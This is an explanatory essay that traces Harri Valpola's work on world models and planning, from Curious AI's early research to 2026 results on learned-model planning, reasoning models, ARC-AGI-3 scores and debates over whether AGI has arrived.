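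They tested this on a simulated industrial process, a drone and a four-legged robot. In each case the program collected 10,000 steps at random and then 15,000 more, either at random or by seeking out unfamiliar trajectories. Seeking them out cut the model's prediction error from 44.8 to 26.2 on the industrial process, from 10.3 to 7.6 on the drone, and from 7.5 to 6.4 on the robot. The paper doesn't measure how much better the program then performed its tasks.

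In a chemical plant, an unfamiliar trajectory could lead to an explosion. Di Palo and Valpola suggest limiting unfamiliarity, so that the program explores new trajectories but rejects any that are too unfamiliar. This is sensible, but someone has to choose the limit, and the measure can't distinguish harmless unfamiliar actions from dangerous ones.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues wrote that they were applying their method to industrial processes and autonomous mobile machines, and Valpola gave a Helsinki seminar that FCAI lists as *Real-world model-based reinforcement learning with deep neural networks*. But the published results are all from simulators, so they do not fully support the 2017 claim to have solved the problem. The method does find actions that lead to a goal by trying out and improving many plans, as the organisers of The SHIFT said neural networks had to do, but it tries them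 inside the model, where mistakes do no real damage.

### Planning in learned models in 2026

Researchers are still working on the problem that the 2019 paper described. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared how close a plan gets to its goal in the simulator with how close the model predicts it will get. In a maze task, the gap between the two grew as the gradient planner worked, because the predictions kept improving while the results in the simulator did not. The cross-entropy method showed almost no gap.

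They address this by changing the model and leaving the planner unconstrained. During training, they look for the small changes to states and actions that most increase the model's error and train the model on those too, much as Goodfellow and colleagues trained classifiers on altered images. Gradient planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. Adding the planner's failed trajectories to the training data did not help.

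Planning many steps ahead is harder. In *Gradient-based planning for world models at longer horizons*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) write that such planning "remains fragile" even though world models have become much better at prediction. They give three reasons. First, the planner must trace the effect of an early action through every later prediction, and this effect can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Second, a good plan may have to move away from the goal at first, for instance to get round a wall, so a planner that always heads for the goal gets stuck. Third, models that work with images have the same weakness as the panda classifier.

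The technical paper, *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of the third problem. A planner can work on all the steps of a plan at once if it is allowed to adjust the intermediate states as well as the actions. But a barely visible change to a state was then enough to make the model predict that doing nothing would reach a distant goal in one step. For most of the search, the group's planner, GRASP, therefore uses only the model's sensitivity to actions, not to states. It also adds noise to the states so that the search doesn't settle too early.

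This helps, but success rates still drop as plans get longer. In Push-T, where the program pushes a T-shaped block into position, GRASP succeeded in 59.0% of attempts with plans of 40 steps, slightly below the cross-entropy method's 61.4%. With 80 steps, GRASP succeeded in 10.4% of attempts and the cross-entropy method in 2.8%.

Planning can fail even with a perfect model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model of a robot arm with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that ended closest to a target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model managed 40% at that distance, so nearly all of the failure came from judging a long task by its first few steps. A robot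 hand may have to move away from the target to grip an object, and if the planner's predictions stop before the grip, it rates that move as a step in the wrong direction.

On whole tasks, planning with the learned model succeeded 30% of the time when the planner looked five steps ahead and replanned along the way. The success rate rose to 47% when the planner looked all the way to the goal, and to 76% when it had nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration.

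The use of subgoals is consistent with how Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes planning. He told Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that researchers had understood since the 1960s that planning with one simple, uniform model is hopeless. Nobody could plan a holiday by working out 800 million muscle movements in advance, so people plan at many levels, from booking a flight down to moving a finger.

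Russell also objected to the excitement about world models in general. AI researchers had used them "since the 1950s", he said, and proposing them now was "about as novel and ingenious as suggesting that mathematics could be useful for physics". He was responding to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, but the objection applies to Valpola too. Valpola emphasized models that a machine learns for itself, whereas programmers wrote many of the early ones by hand. But learned models were not new in 2019 either, and Boney, Di Palo and colleagues cite several earlier ones. Russell's point counts against any claim that the idea was original, but if anything it supports Valpola's view that planning needs a model.

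LeCun's group has since built the kind of hierarchy Russell described. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) train a stack of world models in which each level predicts further ahead and in less detail than the one below. The top level plans a rough path to the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the next level down. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, the upper levels represented its position but not the exact pose of its legs. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%, with less computation. The 2019 paper had suggested hierarchy as one possible answer to the problem of long plans. It isn't a complete answer, since three levels did badly on Push-T, probably because the recordings were too short to train the upper levels.

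*WARP-JEPA* (2026), from November, adds small networks that propose plans for these models, so the planner doesn't have to search from scratch each time. On long tasks, this made the program 9.6 to 18.8 times faster and raised success by up to 33 percentage points. The method doesn't change the world model, however, and with one four-level model of Push-T, no planner succeeded in more than 1.2% of attempts.

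## From a missing ingredient to "AGI is already here", 2021 to 2026

By the time these newer planners appeared, Curious AI was no longer an independent company. *Curious AI*, a page from DCVC, a venture capital firm that invested in 2017, lists the company as acquired by Apple. *Acquisitions*, a list from the trade publication AppleInsider, dates the purchase to January 2021 and gives the price as unknown, but notes that news of Apple's deals can surface months late.

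Valpola discusses his career at Apple in the 2026 podcast, but Aalto University's summary gives no details of his work there. The investor FOV Ventures writes that the Curious AI team spent three years at Apple. Valpola co-founded System 2 AI in 2023, so either the three years are approximate or the sale took place before January 2021. He is the new company's chief scientist, and his colleagues there include Alexander Ilin, a co-author of Curious AI's planning papers. FOV Ventures says the company is building "true digital co-workers", almost the same term Curious AI used for its own product.

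### A coworker built from a language model

The new coworker starts from a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025), with Valpola as last author, connect such a model to databases and office software so that it can carry out tasks. The usual way to teach such a system about a job is to put instructions in its prompt, the text it receives before it acts. As the number of jobs grows, the prompt gets longer and the system performs worse. The paper compares the system to a person who can't form new memories and depends on handwritten notes.

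Their alternative is to train the instructions into the model's weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the hints. Another, the student, usually doesn't, and training adjusts it until it acts as if it did:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s) \approx \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s, h)$$

Here $s$ is the task and everything that has happened so far, $h$ is the hints, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible next action $a$. A person then watches the trained model work, identifies the kinds of mistake it makes and writes a hint for each. A script or another language model finds every place where that mistake occurs and inserts the hint, so one correction can fix many errors. The training then starts again.

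Alakuijala and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's open-weights language model. When its prompt explained only the tools, it completed 66.1% of the tasks in ToolQA, a set of questions that require looking things up, and 17.2% of those in OfficeBench, which covers work with email, calendars and spreadsheets. Detailed advice on the task at hand raised these figures to 96.9% and 89.1%. After three rounds of training, the trained model made fewer errors on ToolQA without advice than the original model made with the right advice in its prompt. It also beat GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two more advanced models. However, the ToolQA questions came from 100 templates, so the test questions probably resembled the training ones, and the knowledge came from people who already understood the tasks. The experiment shows that the model can learn from a coach, but it provides little evidence of how the model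 would cope with a situation that nobody had prepared it for.

At every step the model writes an inner monologue, then a piece of computer code, and then receives the result of running it. The model deliberates in this way, but it has no separate world model for trying out actions first and no separate planner. Valpola's company, System 2 AI, still lists among its aims world models that let systems "simulate, predict, and plan", and active learning, which means choosing the experiences that will teach the system most. Di Palo and Valpola had tried a form of active learning in 2018.

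### The 2026 podcast

Valpola is the guest in the first episode of Aalto University's *Ja ihminen loi älyn* ("And humankind created intelligence"), a podcast by the AI researchers Arno Solin and Eric Malmi. The words "AGI is already here" appear on the episode's picture. According to Aalto University, Valpola claims this in the episode and also discusses challenges in robotics and how to distribute the benefits of AI evenly.

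Aalto's summaries do not give his definition of AGI or his reasons. The episode is in Finnish, and no transcript or press account is known. He may think reasoning models supply the deliberate thinking he found missing in 2018, or he may now define AGI less strictly.

It is also unclear which AI systems Valpola had seen when he recorded the episode. The file address of the podcast's cover image points to July 2026, and Aalto last updated the page in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which prompted several prominent people to say that AGI had arrived, was new in September, and he may have recorded the episode before then.

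### Deliberation in text

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Without this training, a language model tends to answer a hard question straight away, much like System 1. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on a partial result, notice a mistake or try another approach. Developers strengthen this ability with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it solves a problem.

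Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, describe the process with a formula, which in simplified form is

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_z p(a \mid s, z)\, p(z \mid s)$$

where $s$ is what the model knows about the situation, $z$ is a chain of thought and $a$ is the action it then takes. The sum covers every chain of thought the model might write, though on any one occasion it writes only one. Training makes the useful chains more likely. Nothing in the formula requires $z$ to include a prediction of what the action will do.

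Researchers have adopted Kahneman's term for this. *Program Distillation* (2026) uses "System 2" for a language model's explicit reasoning, and mentions "System 2 distillation", which trains a model to directly give answers it previously had to work out. People do something similar when they practise a skill until it becomes automatic.

Reasoning models can be taken as support for Valpola's argument, because they added slow, deliberate thinking to networks that had been good at fast prediction. But he had also called for a learned world model and a way of planning with it. Reasoning models have no part dedicated to either, so their success can equally suggest that he identified the right weakness but proposed an unnecessary remedy.

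The disagreement is about what a chain of thought contains. Suppose an operator asks a reasoning model about running a chemical reactor five degrees hotter. The model might write that pressure will build up in a tank downstream, consider opening a valve, and then recommend a smaller increase. The first step predicts an action's result, and comparing the alternatives is a simple form of planning. In that case the model does imagine outcomes, but the knowledge it uses is spread through the same weights as everything else it learned.

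Deng and colleagues think that ordinary chains of thought do this too haphazardly, so they train a language model to follow a more definite procedure. At each turn, the model decides whether it needs a plan. If so, it writes down the current state, a proposed action, the predicted next state, the next action and so on. They call this simulation "System II". The language model itself serves as the world model and makes its predictions in words.

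Their model, with 30 billion weights, was about as accurate overall as models with 685 billion to a trillion weights. It also used 25.8% to 95.3% less reasoning text than comparable models of its size. Reinforcement learning made its plans 22.8% longer on average but barely increased how often it planned. These results suggest that explicit prediction is useful, although the comparison models come from other groups and differ in more than how they plan.

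The way Deng and colleagues made their training data weakens their claim that ordinary chains of thought lack predicted future states. They took chains of thought from an existing reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and had another language model reconstruct the plans and predicted states from them. The second model may have filled in some gaps, but the original text must have contained a good deal of planning for this to work.

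### Unfamiliar games

In 2018, Valpola complained to Business Finland that AI could not handle new situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability almost directly. Its 135 handmade games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan.

Reasoning models' early results on ARC-AGI-3 were dismal. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. After studying 160 recorded games, the foundation called the most common failure "true local effect, false world model". In one game, Opus noticed that one button rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it should rotate the container before pouring to copy a target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris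 or Breakout, and sometimes won a level by luck and carried a wrong theory into the next.

Both models could already reason in text, so these failures are good evidence that deliberation is not enough without an accurate idea of how the world works. But the models may have failed partly because they lost track of their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, with one setting that kept its reasoning from one move to the next and another that condensed long conversations. Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

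GPT-6 Astra then came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and can condense long conversations. The table gives the scores, in per cent, at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup, notes only | Hidden reasoning kept |
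|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With notes alone, more reasoning mostly led to better play, apart from the odd result at the lowest setting. When the model could keep its earlier work, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. This suggests that remembering what it had learned about a game mattered more than thinking longer about each move. However, the model may still work some things out in text when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

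Astra also learned the games quickly. At maximum effort, in the setup that kept its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, because a program might solve a game only after far more experimenting than a person would need.

Its notes amounted to a compact world model. They recorded where objects were, what each control did and which actions should come next, as in "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run code. It built a model of each game, along with search programs and planners. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and then for patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

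This is very close to what Valpola wanted in 2018. DeepMind's programmers had to give AlphaGo the rules of Go, but Astra worked out the rules by playing and then planned with them. The difference is that nobody had to design the world model and planner in advance, because a general language model wrote them when they were useful. The model apparently didn't need them as separate programs, since the setup that produced 99.9% did not rely on running code.

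The games are much simpler than a chemical plant. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed. A few exact rules can describe such a game completely and avoid the small numerical errors that made planning with Curious AI's neural world models fragile.

### Whether AGI has arrived

Other prominent figures have made claims similar to Valpola's. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and does not claim that Astra meets this standard.

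The AGI Society compares Astra with very different tests that researchers have proposed. Alan Turing's imitation game requires human-like conversation. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. For Turing's test, the society has to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and it says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

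Astra's scores on more conventional tests are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls a newer Anthropic model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" here means very strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others.

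The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. OpenAI reports that an unreleased model generated its proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Valpola might not find this distinction important, since in 2018 he expected general AI to emerge from a long succession of systems. It is unclear from the Aalto summaries whether he now has a single system in mind.

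Evidence from ordinary work is less favourable to the claim. The research organisation Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They argue that benchmarks can make AI look more capable than it is at real jobs, partly because test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

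Newer models did not close the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch's staff are specialists, and most people would also fail at much of their work. The results are evidence that AI cannot replace a skilled colleague, but they do not show whether its abilities are as broad as an ordinary person's.

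In April 2026, Kalle Kulonen, a doctoral researcher at Tampere University, made an argument that sounds much like Valpola's from 2018. His *Kielimalleista maailmamalleihin* ("From language models to world models") argues that a language model is not enough when a task is hard to put into words. When asked what happens if a glass of water falls on a stone floor, a language model can describe the broken glass and the spill, but a world model that has learned from video can predict how the scene will look, which is more helpful to a robot that has to clean up.

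One of Kulonen's examples is a maze that GPT-5.4 worked on for a minute and a half before proposing a route through a wall. This is weak evidence of a lasting limit, since within months Astra was writing programs to solve a maze-like game. Kulonen's point about physical skill is stronger, because success in a turn-based game does not show that a machine could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Kulonen suggests combining the two kinds of model, citing NVIDIA's DreamDojo, which learned from about five years' worth of video of people doing everyday things and can simulate a robot doing them.

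Kulonen also estimates that human-level AI is at least 10 to 25 years away if it needs a "brain" as large as a person's. By this estimate, the largest current systems have about as many connections as a mouse's brain, and the world's computing power would have to grow 10,000-fold. But Kulonen presents this as a thought experiment, and says that mouse-sized systems already outperform every human at some narrow tasks, so size is a poor guide to what a system can do.

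Another gap is learning from experience. According to System 2 AI, most systems are still "trained once, deployed once" and rarely improve through use. A person in a new job gets better at it over months, and under ARC Prize's definition an AGI would have to learn about as efficiently. Valpola's company is therefore still trying to build an ability that some definitions of AGI require.
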